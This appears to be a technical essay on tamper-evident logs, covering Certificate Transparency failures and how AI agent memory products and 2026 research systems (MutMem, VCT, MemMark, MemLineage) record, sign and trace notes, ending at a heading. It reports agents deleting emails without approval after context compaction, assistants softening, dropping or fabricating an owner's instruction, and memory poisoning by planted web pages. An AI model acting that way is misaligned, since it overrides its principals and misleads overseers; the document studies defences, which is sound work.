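| The log never added a certificate it had promised to add | 6 | 6 |
| The log added certificates too late | 5 | 0 |
| The log was unavailable for several days | 5 | 3 |
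| The log signed contradictory commitments | 4 | 4 |
| The log lost data | 1 | 1 |
| An entry did not match the tree | 1 | 1 |
| Someone compromised the log's private key | 1 | 1 |

Ayer attributes only one of the 23 to a security compromise. According to a transparency.dev summary of his talk, checks meant to catch malicious logs have in practice caught innocent mistakes. That is reassuring, but the count can include only failures that somebody noticed, and a split view aimed at a single reader would be much harder to notice than an outage.

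Ayer's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) describes how a single wrong bit caused DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log to fail. On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor downloaded the log's first 65,569,149 entries and calculated a root that differed from the one the log had signed. He traced the problem to entry 65,562,066, which DigiCert reported had "shifted one bit" before the log signed the root. Ayer tested this explanation by flipping each bit of the correct hash in turn, and found one of the resulting hashes in the tree.

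In the toy tree, this would be like recording d3's value as 8 when the note has nine words. The signed root would be 96, but anyone who counted the words and recomputed the root would get 03.

DigiCert could not repair the log. It would have needed other data that produced the wrong hash, which nobody can feasibly find. It also could not sign a corrected root, because it had already signed a root for that number of entries. In *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021), Chrome's team announced that it would retire the log on 21 July. A hardware error or a cosmic ray can flip a bit, and the team found no evidence that DigiCert was at fault.

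The failure didn't affect people browsing the web. Chrome and Apple require at least one timestamp from a currently approved log, but the others can come from logs retired after signing them. A certificate with timestamps from Yeti 2022 and one approved log therefore kept working. An assistant's memory stored in a single log would have no such backup.

A log run by the Chinese company TrustAsia came closer than Yeti 2022 to replacing an old entry with a new one. Ayer (2020) reported in *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs* that the log had signed two commitments and could not produce a valid consistency proof between them. One commitment was for 228,935 entries, but Kurt Roeckx, who had saved many of the log's commitments, found that the log had passed that size two weeks earlier and already had more than 454,000 entries.

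TrustAsia found that, after cloning its live log for stress tests, it had mistakenly connected a test machine to the live system. Some certificates had gone into the test database, and two copies of the tree had begun to diverge under the same key, which amounted to an accidental split view. Chrome's team said the contradiction broke the log's append-only property and decided to retire the affected logs.

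An earlier case led to a dispute about how strict the rule should be. In February 2017, an Amazon storage outage prevented the security company Venafi from backing up its log. When the log restarted, it loaded an outdated copy and signed a commitment based on that copy. The wrong commitment was public for about two minutes and reached nine monitors. Ayer also noticed that one position in the log held a different certificate from the one he had recorded there (*Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, 2017).

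Ben Laurie, one of the designers of Certificate Transparency, argued in the same discussion that the log should stay in use if Venafi could show that it still held every certificate covered by the wrong commitment. Ayer disagreed because the log's signature could not be withdrawn, so every program that received the wrong commitment would keep raising an alarm. Ryan Sleevi, a participant from the Chromium project, added that a log could sign a timestamp while it was in the wrong state and then lose the certificate when it returned to the right one, and nobody would know until the certificate turned up. Venafi said it had signed no timestamps in that period, but Ayer still counted the failure as fatal in a later tally.

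The strict rule seems right to me in one respect that matters for any log: 

someone who holds two contradictory signatures can't tell an accident from fraud.

### The move to simpler logs

Ayer traced six of the 23 failures to logs that signed promises to add certificates before adding them, and suspected the same cause in four more. He blamed another six on unsuitable storage, mainly databases that were slow to recover or ran out of space. For example, in *DigiCert working to address log issues* (2025), DigiCert said that an overloaded database had apparently lost entries from its Nessie 2025 log, and recommended that Chrome retire the log. Ayer advises operators to return a timestamp only after signing and storing a commitment that covers the certificate. He estimates that this and two other precautions would have prevented 12 to 18 of the failures.

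The newer "static" logs follow much of this advice. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) explains why Let's Encrypt moved to them. Let's Encrypt issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013, and its older logs cost nearly a million dollars a year to run. Each part of a log took up 7 to 10 terabytes in a database, and readers who tried to download everything sometimes overloaded it.

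A static log stores its tree in files called tiles, each with up to 256 hashes or certificates. A full tile never changes, so the operator can keep it in cheap storage and readers can fetch copies from a cache. The log holds each submission briefly, adds it to the tree with others, and only then returns the timestamp. The authority waits a little longer, but the log no longer issues a timestamp for a certificate that it might then fail to add.

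Ayer calls RFC 9162, the official 2021 replacement for 2013's RFC 6962, "dead-on-arrival", partly because it was incompatible with existing software. The logs in use in 2026 follow either RFC 6962 or the static design, which lets authorities keep using the same submission protocol. By December 2025, almost half of the logs for certificates expiring in early 2027 were static.

Let's Encrypt stopped accepting entries in its RFC 6962 logs at the end of November 2025 and scheduled their shutdown for the end of February 2026. Other certificate authorities have moved more slowly. In April, *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (Valsorda, 2026) found that only Let's Encrypt spread its certificates evenly across the available logs, while other authorities mostly used those of Google, DigiCert and Sectigo. An engineer at Sectigo noted in the same discussion that Apple still required at least one timestamp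 from an RFC 6962 log. Chrome had a similar rule, but in *Discussion* (DeBlasio, 2025) its team proposed dropping it.

Static logs can fail too. *Retire halloumi2026h2* (van Pelt, 2025) reports that a software bug put incorrect data at two positions in a new static log. IPng Networks retired the log on 8 September 2025, about two weeks after launching that series of logs.

Even a certificate log that works properly is temporary. Each log accepts only certificates whose expiry dates fall in a set period, usually six months long, and its operator can shut it down once they have all expired. When the log Tuscolo2025h2 closed in January 2026, its operator offered the contents as a download, according to *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda, 2026). An instruction such as d3 has no expiry date, so a firm that used temporary logs would have to copy the instruction into each new one.

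### Authorities that chose the wrong logs

In December 2025, Ayer found that 16 authorities had issued certificates that some or all major browsers rejected. Most had used timestamps from logs that were not yet ready for general use. Apple and Chrome each publish a list of logs with their current status, and an authority should use only logs that both lists mark as usable. Ayer suspected that the authorities had ignored the status or read only Chrome's list.

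Google and possibly others had contributed to the confusion. Because of a human error, Chrome added two of Google's own logs 40 days late. Two DigiCert logs were missing from Apple's list, for reasons Ayer could not determine. The authorities still had enough other logs to choose from.

Cybertrust Japan and NAVER made a different mistake with the extra data that static logs put in their timestamps. A certificate authority has to copy this data exactly into the certificate, but Cybertrust Japan left the field empty and NAVER used the wrong encoding, so the signatures no longer matched. NAVER would almost certainly have noticed if it had checked the signatures before issuing the certificates.

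When Ayer published his account, only five of the 16 had fixed their systems. The mistakes inconvenienced website owners and their visitors but didn't let unlogged certificates through. However, if an assistant were so strict that it ignored every note with a faulty timestamp, a formatting error in d3 could make it overlook a genuine instruction.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

The Fina case shows what can happen when the logs work but nobody acts on their contents. Cloudflare's service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Millions of devices use it, and some check its certificate before sending it queries. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission.

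Fina told Cloudflare that it had issued the twelve certificates for internal tests and that someone had entered the addresses incorrectly. It revoked the first after 33 minutes and several others within a few minutes, but one from May 2025 remained valid for more than three months. Fina also submitted all twelve to public logs, where anyone could have found them.

A post about the certificates appeared on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare received two reports through its reporting programme over the next two days, but its staff misjudged both. It responded on 3 September, after a message on a public mailing list. *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) listed three certificates that were still valid that day. Fina revoked them the next morning, more than 18 months after it had issued the first of the twelve certificates.

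Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice. It runs certificate logs and a monitoring service that warns customers about unexpected certificates. It lists three failures of its own:

- Its monitoring system did not send alerts for certificates issued for numerical addresses.
- It had not set up enough filtering, and it had too many certificates for staff to review the alerts by hand.
- Because of all these alerts, it had not turned on monitoring for all of its domains.

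Monitoring can work much faster. Facebook's security team once found two certificates that violated its internal policies, and both were revoked within hours, before anyone had used them. The logs worked in both this case and the slower one, so the difference was who was reading them.

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the Fina certificates to impersonate its service. An attacker would have needed a certificate's private key, a victim whose device trusted Fina, and a way to intercept the victim's traffic. Microsoft's list of trusted authorities included Fina, but the default lists of Chrome, Mozilla, Apple and Android did not. Fina said it had kept the private keys in its own controlled environment and destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this.

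Cloudflare also called the detection "a lucky one". The logs contained the evidence only because Fina chose to submit the certificates. Browsers require proof of logging, but most programs that look up internet addresses don't, so unlogged certificates would still have worked in those that trusted Fina.

Participants in the discussion of Zhang's report searched the logs for Fina's certificates and soon found one for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle, and others for private network addresses and for names containing spaces. Cloudflare has promised better alerts and says it is working to bring Certificate Transparency to programs other than browsers.

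## How have AI memory systems used these designs?

AI companies have mostly adopted the simplest part of these designs, a history of earlier versions, and left out the proofs. One example is Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for developers to run agents built on Claude. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a memory store as a collection of text documents that the agent sees as a folder. The agent can edit or delete the documents with ordinary file tools, but every change adds a "memory version" that later edits don't alter. The feature is in public beta, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*.

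### An editable memory with a history

Suppose the purchasing firm keeps each note as a separate document. If the assistant deletes d3, the service adds a version marked "deleted" that records the time and the session responsible. The previous version still contains the text. To restore d3, the firm fetches that version and saves its text as a new version.

In Anthropic's service, the current set of documents is the official record, and the service also keeps its history. An employee who edits the notes through the service therefore always creates a version, whereas ordinary files with a log added by a developer can be edited without updating the log.

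The service also records the agent's reads in the session's list of events, alongside its writes, so the firm can check whether the assistant opened d3 before it ordered from Supplier B.

A version does not always show who was behind a change. According to Anthropic's technical reference *Memory Versions*, a version can identify a person, an API key (a credential that programs use), a service account or a session. When the agent makes the change, the version records only the session, and an investigator has to look up who started that session.

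The history is also fairly short. Anthropic keeps each version for 30 days after the change, and keeps recent versions of an existing document for longer. Suppose the assistant recorded d3 on 1 March and somebody deletes it on 20 April. The version with the text is then 50 days old and its document no longer exists, so Anthropic's rules would apparently allow the service to discard that version at once. This would leave a record of the deletion without the deleted words. Anthropic advises customers who need a longer history to export it.

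Deleting a whole store also deletes its history, which could happen during routine tidying. Anthropic offers a "dreaming" session that consolidates scattered notes into a new store, and suggests that customers then archive or delete the original. If the consolidation dropped d3, only a firm that had archived the original could find out.

Customers can also redact a version, for example to remove a leaked password. Redaction erases the text, the document's path, its size and its SHA-256 hash, but keeps the record of who made the change and when. Erasing the hash stops anyone from using it to test guesses at redacted text, such as a telephone number, but it also stops anyone from later using the history to confirm what the redacted version contained.

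A person, an API key or a service account can redact, but Anthropic says that "agents do not have a redact capability". This restriction is sensible as long as the firm doesn't leave an API key where the assistant can use it. An employee with a key could delete d3 and then redact the old version. The history would show that someone had used this key to remove something, but not what they removed.

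Anthropic's documentation describes no proof that an outsider could check. Each version carries a hash of its text, which programs can use to avoid overwriting each other's edits. But the hashes don't form a chain, and the documentation mentions no signed commitments. The accountant would have to trust the history the service returned. The firm could improve on this by exporting new versions every evening, chaining their hashes and emailing her the latest hash.

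Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* describes a similar history for the Memory Bank product, with different limits. Google keeps revisions for 365 days by default, but developers can shorten the period or turn revisions off, even for a single request. After someone deletes a memory, its history remains available for at most 48 hours.

The 48-hour limit is risky because Memory Bank can automatically delete memories that it classifies as invalidated by new information. If it wrongly deleted d3 on a Friday evening, the history could be gone before anyone returned to work on Monday. While the history lasts, it is more informative than Anthropic's in one respect, because a revision can show the facts that the software extracted from a conversation before merging them with an existing memory. A developer can then see whether the extraction or the merging went wrong.

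### Memories that only accumulate

Mem0, which sells memory software for agents, has stopped its software from rewriting memories when it learns something new. The older version used one model call to extract facts from a conversation and another to decide whether to add, update or delete memories. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that updates sometimes erased important details and deletions sometimes removed facts that mattered later. The new version makes one call and only adds memories. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the software keeps both cities so that it can still interpret a remark about the user's old neighborhood.

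*Mem0*, a May 2026 review on a personal website, found that the open-source Mem0 software's command for adding memories inserted only new records. Add-only is therefore a rule in the program, and Mem0's announcement describes no hashes or signatures that would reveal a change made directly in the database.

Mem0 reported large improvements on two tests that ask questions about long conversations.

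| Test | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, overall | 71.4 | 92.5 |
| LongMemEval, overall | 67.8 | 94.4 |
| LongMemEval, facts that changed | 79.5 | 93.6 |
| LongMemEval, questions about time | 51.1 | 97.0 |
| LongMemEval, what the assistant had said | 46.4 | 98.2 |

These figures don't isolate the effect of keeping old memories, because in the same release Mem0 also improved its search and began linking memories that mention the same person or place. It also began storing facts stated by the assistant, such as a confirmed booking, which the old version often ignored. That change probably explains most of the gain in the last row. Mem0 ran the tests itself, on a paid platform with features missing from the open-source version.

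A third test, BEAM, points to a likely weakness in resolving contradictions. On histories of one million tokens (the word fragments that models process), Mem0 scored 64.1 overall but only 35.7 in that category, its lowest score of ten. An add-only memory keeps both Mill Street and Station Road, so the system has to choose between them when reading. Mem0 published no BEAM scores for its old version, so we can't tell whether overwriting would have done better.

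Mem0 also ranks recently used memories higher in searches and idle ones lower. A low rank can have much the same effect as deleting or hiding a memory, although Mem0 promises that "Nothing is ever deleted or hidden". If the firm bought only from Supplier A for a year, d3 would go unused and its rank would fall before the first order from Supplier B.

Amazon's AgentCore is closer to event sourcing. It stores each message or tool call in short-term memory as a dated event that nobody can change. A model then uses these events to add to or update long-term memory, or leaves it unchanged. According to AWS's *Building smarter AI agents*, the software marks outdated memories as invalid instead of deleting them immediately, so the mark is a kind of tombstone.

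### MutMem: signed changes to a memory's weight

Three research systems from 2026 add the hashes and signatures that these products lack. The evidence for all three comes from preprints whose authors tested their own systems.

Saidi (2026), in *MutMem*, deals with changes to how often a search returns a memory. MutMem gives each memory a weight between 0.1 and 3, raises it when the memory proves useful, and lowers it when the memory misleads. Without further evidence, nobody could tell an adjustment by the software from an employee's edit to the database. The rule for adjustments is:

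new weight = old weight × exp(0.2 × tanh(s))

Here s is the number of good outcomes recorded for the memory minus the number of bad ones. The function tanh keeps the effect of s between −1 and 1, so no single adjustment can change the weight by more than about a fifth. Suppose d2, which names Supplier A as the preferred supplier, starts with a weight of 1. After the first late delivery, s is −1 and the weight drops to 0.859. After the second, s is −2 and the weight drops to 0.708. The program would then return d2 less often, but the weight cannot fall below 0.1.

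For each adjustment, the software adds a record to the memory's hash chain and signs a hash that covers the company, the memory, the old weight, the new weight and the chain record. If an employee sets d2's weight back to 1 in the database, the weight no longer matches the last signed adjustment. The employee could recalculate the hashes but couldn't produce the signature without the secret key.

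That key belongs to a part of the memory software called the housekeeper, so MutMem protects against someone who can edit the database but can't get the key. It offers no protection against someone who steals the key, and little against a dishonest vendor who runs the software. An outside checker also needs a trustworthy copy of the matching public key, because an attacker who replaced both the database and that copy could make the forged database pass the check.

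Saidi tested the system on an isolated database. He altered a recorded field, a signature, a current weight and the record of which key was in use, and the checking program detected all four changes. The software also rejected several improper requests, including direct changes to a weight and signatures copied from another memory or another company. These results are encouraging, but the same person chose the attacks and built the defences. The adjustments took little time and storage. Over 20 of them, the median time was 4.9 milliseconds and the average size was 966 bytes.

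MutMem also issues a receipt for every search. The software builds a Merkle tree over the memories it returned, in order, and signs a record that contains the root. The purchasing firm could use the receipt to show whether a search had returned d3 before the assistant placed the order, which an intact log of the notes can't do. The receipt wouldn't show whether the model used d3.

### VCT: conversations with branches

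VCT protects the conversation in which the owner gave an instruction, while MutMem covers what the software later does with that instruction. Xing and colleagues began with the problem of authenticating chat transcripts in court. Plaintiffs suing Character Technologies and OpenAI have submitted such transcripts as evidence, and an affidavit in a US criminal case cited the defendant's questions to ChatGPT. Screenshots are easy to forge, and the provider controls the stored version, so courts have had to rely on seized devices, admissions or the assumption that nobody altered the provider's records.

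An ordinary hash chain doesn't suit a chat, because users can edit an earlier question or ask for a different answer. Suppose the owner asks which supplier is cheaper, then regenerates the answer. VCT keeps the first answer and starts a new branch just before it. Each branch is its own hash chain of questions and answers, and the final hashes of all the branches go into a Merkle tree.

```
account root (signed by the user and the provider)
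    root of conversation 1
        last hash of branch A (first answer)
        last hash of branch B (regenerated answer)
    root of conversation 2
        last hash of its only branch
```

The user and the provider hold separate keys and both sign the account root, so the provider can't later alter an answer without contradicting its own signature, and the user can't credibly present an invented one. The user's devices derive the same secret key independently, so the provider never has to pass it between them.

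Xing and colleagues rejected public logs like those of Certificate Transparency, partly because people don't want strangers to read their chats. In VCT, the user's own devices, such as a phone and a laptop, compare signed account roots over an encrypted channel. If the provider shows the devices different histories, they will hold two contradictory roots that it signed. Before raising an alarm, they have to allow for messages that one device has not yet received, so the protocol merges additions made on different devices and handles deletions one at a time.

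When a user deletes a conversation, the provider replaces its root with one marked as deleted. The marked root preserves evidence of the earlier state, so someone who kept a copy of the text might still be able to show that it matched. When a user shares part of a conversation, VCT copies the chosen exchanges into a new hash chain that both parties sign, and the recipient can check it without relying on the provider's website.

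Xing and colleagues argue that a forger would have to break standard cryptography. In their Python prototype, the main cryptographic operations took at most a few milliseconds, and the extra data added 0.9% to the storage for 21 KB of text. A commercial service with millions of accounts would be a much harder test.

VCT wouldn't detect it if the assistant dropped d3 from a separate file of notes. But the owner's original words would still be in the signed conversation, so the owner could prove that the assistant had received the instruction.

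### MemMark: whose memory is this?

*MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) is for cases where someone has copied a memory store and may have rewritten everything in it, including its logs and the labels naming its owner. It hides the owner's mark in the choices the software makes as it writes memories. For example, d5 could equally well say "Supplier A has delivered late twice" or "Two deliveries from Supplier A came late". The software can also choose which existing memory to update or link to the new one.

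1. The software asks the model for four acceptable options and a weight for each.
2. The owner's secret key determines which option the software picks. To anyone without the key, the picks look like random choices that follow the model's weights.
3. The software hashes the context, the options, the weights, the choice and a value derived from the key.
4. At the end of the session, it puts these hashes in a Merkle tree and signs the root.

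Anyone with the owner's key can later replay the choices and recover a hidden 40-bit identifier. In tests on two existing memory systems, the right key recovered all 40 bits from an unaltered copy of the store, while a wrong key recovered about 15%. The method probably won't work on small memories, because each choice could encode only a little over one bit on average. A 40-bit identifier would need more than thirty choices, and seven purchasing notes are unlikely to provide that many.

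Zhang and colleagues then tried nine attacks at three strengths. On a system called A-MEM, editing the stored records reduced recovery of the mark to an average of 90% at the mildest setting and 47% at the strongest. The edited records failed their hash checks. When the attack removed records, the software reported missing entries but still recovered the whole mark from those that remained. An owner who looked only at the recovered mark could therefore miss the loss of a record such as d3.

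Zhang and colleagues tested the alarm for missing entries on removals by pruning and by merging duplicates, both of which memory systems also do as routine maintenance. An alarm could therefore mean that an employee deleted d3 or that the software removed it during maintenance. The paper leaves distinguishing these cases to future work.

The hidden mark barely changed the average quality of answers, which went from 0.2816 to 0.2804 on a standard scale. But in a separate check on A-MEM, searches found a smaller share of the relevant records, down from 0.597 to 0.533. Part of that drop may be chance, since the share also fell, to 0.560, in a version with signatures and no hidden mark. The drop would still matter to a firm that depends on the assistant finding one particular rule.

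### The systems compared

| System | What it protects | Against whom | Who can check | Can old content go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Managed Agents | Earlier versions of notes, for at least 30 days | The agent | The customer, who has to trust Anthropic | Yes, by redaction or by deleting the store |
| Google's Memory Bank | Earlier versions of notes, for 365 days by default | Mistaken updates | The customer, who has to trust Google | Yes, and the history follows within 48 hours |
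| Mem0 | Old facts when new ones arrive | Mistakes by the model that extracts facts | The customer, who has to trust Mem0 or run the software | Adding a memory never removes one |
| MutMem | Memories, their weights and their trust labels | People who can edit the database but lack the key | Anyone with the records and a trusted public key | Only by erasing the whole database |
| VCT | Conversations and their branches | A dishonest provider, or a user who invents messages | The user's devices, and recipients of shared excerpts | Yes, one conversation at a time, leaving a marked hash |
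| MemMark | Evidence of whose system wrote the memory | Someone who controls a copy of the store | The holder of the secret key | Yes, but the missing entry raises an alarm |

Managed Agents with a nightly export is probably the most practical choice for the purchasing firm today. VCT comes closest to protecting the firm from its provider, but the provider would have to adopt it first.

### When the writer is also the reader

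An AI assistant reads its notes before it acts, so a false note can affect both what it does and what it records afterward. An ordinary server never reads its own log, so a false line misleads only the people who investigate later. Anthropic warns that if an agent handles untrusted material, such as a web page with hidden instructions, an attacker could get it to write harmful text into its memory, which it would treat as trusted in later sessions. The version history would help trace the text to a session, but only after somebody noticed the problem.

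Anthropic recommends giving agents read-only access to any store they don't need to change. The firm could put the owner's instructions, d0 to d4, in a read-only store and let the assistant write d5 and d6 in another. The assistant then couldn't delete d3.

Privacy makes it harder to find false notes. Strangers discovered the unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1 because anyone could read the logs, but the firm doesn't want strangers to read its addresses, spending limits and opinions of suppliers. The accountant has to read the notes and know what the owner said to recognize a false note or a missing instruction. VCT's comparison between devices needs no outsider, but it requires at least two devices. An owner with a single laptop would have to send the signed roots to someone else.

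A memory system that keeps everything also keeps mistakes. AWS's *Designing lifecycle policies for AgentCore memory* describes a customer support agent that brought up a billing dispute as if it were still open, four months after it was resolved. Another agent repeated advice from instructions that newer ones had replaced.

MutMem keeps a suspicious memory and attaches a signed label to it. Saidi tested this with 100 questions and, for each, five false passages written to mislead the model. With the labels off, false passages reached the top five search results for 94 questions, and the model answered 40% correctly, compared with 71% when there were no false passages. With the labels on, no false passage reached the top five, and accuracy was 65%. Results against new attacks may well be worse, because Saidi had tuned the detector on the same material.

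The detector also put a warning label on 4 of 18,808 genuine passages. Because MutMem had kept them, a later signed label could clear them, whereas deletion would have made the mistake permanent. Until a label cleared it, a genuine instruction such as d3 could remain in the database without reaching the assistant.

Labels don't help when the text itself must be deleted. People in many countries have a legal right to have personal data erased in some circumstances, and Anthropic lists user deletion requests among the uses of redaction. MutMem can't delete individual memories, so the firm would have to erase the entire database, including d3, to remove one private telephone number.

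## What can a writer who cannot erase still do?

Imagine that the purchasing firm has solved every problem with the keeper. An honest company stores the notes in a Merkle tree, witnesses sign each commitment, and the accountant checks every proof. The assistant still decides what the notes say, and it can get around the rule about Supplier B in four ways without touching an old entry:

- It can leave d3 out of the log.
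- It can record the rule as a mild preference: "If convenient, ask the owner about Supplier B."
- It can add a false d7: "On Monday the owner lifted the Supplier B rule."
- It can add so many later notes that a search no longer returns d3.

### Every proof still verifies

The accountant received a commitment when the log held only d0, d1 and d2. Under the toy rule for trees, the log's root was then 40. The table shows the final root in each case and the consistency proof that connects 40 to it. In the last row, the assistant adds nine notes of six words each, such as "Compared Supplier B order prices today."

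| What the assistant does | Entries | Final root | Consistency proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records everything correctly | 7 | 03 | 4, 9, 48, 92 |
| Leaves out d3 | 6 | 30 | 4, 5, 48, 47 |
| Softens d3 | 7 | 96 | 4, 8, 48, 92 |
| Adds a false d7 | 8 | 42 | 4, 9, 48, 31 |
| Buries d3 | 16 | 45 | 4, 9, 48, 28, 72 |

All five proofs are valid. To check the second one, the accountant combines 48 with 4 and gets 340, or 40, the old root. For the new root, she combines 4 with 5 to get 33, then 48 with 33 to get 369, or 69, then 69 with 47 to get 530, or 30. Both match the roots she holds.

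The root 30 was evidence of fraud when a vendor showed the assistant a log without d3 and the accountant a log with it. Here everyone has the same six entries, so their commitments match and comparing them reveals nothing.

In the last row, d3 is intact and its inclusion proof is 4, 48, 28, 72. But the assistant reads only the notes its search returns, usually a fixed number. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) used a limit of ten in tests of agent memory, with records ranked by similarity to the query. If d6 and the nine new notes all match "order from Supplier B" more closely than d3, they fill the ten places and the assistant doesn't read d3. An altered index would have the same effect, but this index is accurate and all nine notes may be true.

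A search may also fail to show which note is current. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) points out that when a fact has changed several times, every version is equally relevant to a question about it. Ranking by relevance therefore can't put the newest version first. In what Shen and colleagues call the standard arrangement, the agent receives only the text of each record, without its date or status. An assistant that retrieves both d3 and the false d7 would have to guess from the wording which one applies.

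### What the designers promised

The designers of these logs did not claim to prevent any of this. Crosby and Wallach named both clients that "could insert garbage" and insiders' "unlogged activities" as threats. Their model requires clients to behave correctly only while they submit an entry.

Laurie and colleagues wrote that certificate logs "do not themselves prevent misissue", meaning the improper issuing of certificates. The logs don't detect it either. Laurie and colleagues left detection to interested parties such as domain owners, who know which certificates they requested.

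The documentation for *arcaeon-ledger*, a small Python library that keeps hash-chained logs of agents' actions, contains the same admission about AI. Its list of "Non-proofs" includes the warning that a tamper-evident record of a hallucination is still "a hallucination with a checksum".

The library can store a hash of a web page or file that the agent read, so that someone else can fetch the source again and compare. This would help with d5, because the accountant could check the claim about late deliveries against the delivery records. The developer acknowledges that a mismatch would prove little for a web page, because pages change. If the owner gave the instruction in d3 by phone, there is no file to hash.

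### Error, manipulation or deception?

The assistant might have softened d3 to avoid asking, because it summarized carelessly, or because it had read a web page that Supplier B had planted. The note has the same words in all three cases, and so the same hash and valid proofs.

Honest error is common enough that an investigator should consider it first. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an agent reviewed an inbox and suggested emails to delete, under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions while it still had the full conversation. The software then condensed the conversation into a summary, and a scripted message asked the agent to continue. It then deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions. The instruction was missing from the summary in 28 of those 30.

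Repeating the instruction right after the summary reduced the number to 13, so forgetting was only part of the problem. In broader tests, the summarizing methods kept 17% of such instructions on average. If the purchasing assistant writes its notes after its software has condensed the conversation, d3 may be lost before it can be logged.

The inbox experiment used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, but stronger models lose instructions too. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth.

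Salle and colleagues also examined sessions between real users and programming agents, where summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what not to do roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover its progress by rereading its own files, but a rule such as "Ask the owner before any order from Supplier B" may exist only in the conversation.

A model can also record somebody else's claim as the user's decision. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 350 pairs of customer-service histories. In one history of each pair, the user stated a claim directly, while in the other the claim came from a source that couldn't speak for the user, such as a third party or the assistant itself. Seven models wrote memories from these histories, each under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from existing memory systems.

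In 48 of the 49 combinations, some unauthorized claims ended up in memory with more authority than their source had. This happened in 17.8% of cases on average. In a separate test, models that received memories without their source took an unauthorized action 50.3% of the time. A salesman's remark that Supplier B's customers no longer need approval could become d7 this way, without the assistant intending to deceive anyone.

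The one combination without such errors saved none of the unauthorized claims, so a memory can avoid false entries by leaving things out. *HaluMem* (2025), another test of agent memory, reports separate rates of wrong and missed updates for each system. Its researchers can calculate both because they listed in advance the updates each conversation required, but the accountant has no such list for the firm's log.

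Outsiders can exploit the same weaknesses. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes an attack that makes the summary omit a legitimate rule. Supplier B could use this to keep d3 out of the log without writing to it. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) covers studies of how text from untrusted web pages ends up in an agent's memory, the danger Anthropic warns about.

To tell these explanations apart, an investigator needs the original conversation, the pages the assistant read and the summaries its software made. A planted page would point to manipulation, and a summary that left out the rule would suggest an error. Even with all these records, the investigator may be unable to show that a model left something out deliberately.

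### MemLineage: recording what a note came from

*MemLineage* tackles manipulation by recording the sources of each note. It works as follows.

1. Whoever writes an entry signs it. The user, the agent and each tool can have separate keys. The software adds the entry to a Merkle tree of the kind used for certificates.
2. When the agent writes a note, the software records which earlier entries were in its prompt. These are the note's parents. Each gets a weight from 0 to 1 for how strongly it influenced the note.
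3. Every entry has a trust level. The levels are 0 for trusted, 1 for derived from trusted entries, 2 for derived from untrusted ones, and 3 for outside material such as a web page.
4. Before a sensitive action such as a payment, a program called the gate checks the entries that the action relies on. It can refuse if any of them has level 2 or 3.

The rule for a new note is:

trust level = highest level among the parents whose weight is above the threshold

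Suppose the assistant reads Supplier B's web page (level 3) together with d3 (level 0) and writes a new note, "Supplier B no longer needs approval." If the page has a weight of 0.9, d3 has a weight of 0.4, and the threshold is 0.3, both parents count and the note gets level 3. The gate blocks any order that relies on it, even though the assistant's signature is genuine. With a threshold of 0.95, neither parent would count, and the software would treat the note as trusted, which is its default when no parent counts.

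The main experiment used scripts in place of a real model and attacker. It tested three defences against three ways of poisoning a memory. In the table, 1 means the attack succeeded and 0 means it failed.

| How the attacker's text enters the memory | No defence | Signatures and Merkle tree | Lineage and gate added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker writes an entry with an unregistered key | 1 | 0 | 0 |
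| The text arrives by a route the agent accepts, and the agent signs it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The agent summarizes an outside document and signs the summary | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Signatures stopped the first attack because the software rejected the unknown key. They failed against the other two because the agent itself had signed the entries, and the Merkle tree preserved them. I find this the clearest demonstration that an intact log can still be untrustworthy. But the scripts fixed what the agent would do, so the zeros show that the mechanism works as designed and don't measure how often it would protect a real assistant.

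A defence that withheld all memories from the agent also stopped the three attacks, but it failed all four ordinary tasks in the comparison. The full MemLineage system completed those tasks.

### How the threshold can fail

The main experiment gave every parent a weight of 1. This is the cautious choice, since a note then inherits the untrusted label from anything that was in the prompt. A second model can instead judge how much each parent mattered, but the label may then fade as the agent summarizes its own summaries. *MemLineage* simulated a judge whose weights fall by 30% with each step:

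weight at step k = 0.9 × 0.7^(k−1)

The outside page keeps its influence on the final note's label only if every weight along the way is above the threshold.

| Steps from the outside page | Last weight | Threshold 0.10 | Threshold 0.30 | Threshold 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | Label kept | Label kept | Label kept |
| 2 | 0.630 | Label kept | Label kept | Label kept |
| 3 | 0.441 | Label kept | Label kept | Label lost |
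| 5 | 0.216 | Label kept | Label lost | Label lost |

These results agree with the paper's own table. At the fifth step, 0.9 × 0.7^4 is about 0.216, which is below 0.30, so the software ignores the parent and treats the note as trusted. A firm that tested only one step would see the label survive and might wrongly conclude that 0.30 was safe.

For up to five steps, the paper recommends a threshold of 0.10 or less. In its tests, 0.10 was the highest value that worked, although any value below 0.216 would work according to the formula. Lowering the threshold also makes more harmless notes inherit the untrusted label.

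### Tests with real models

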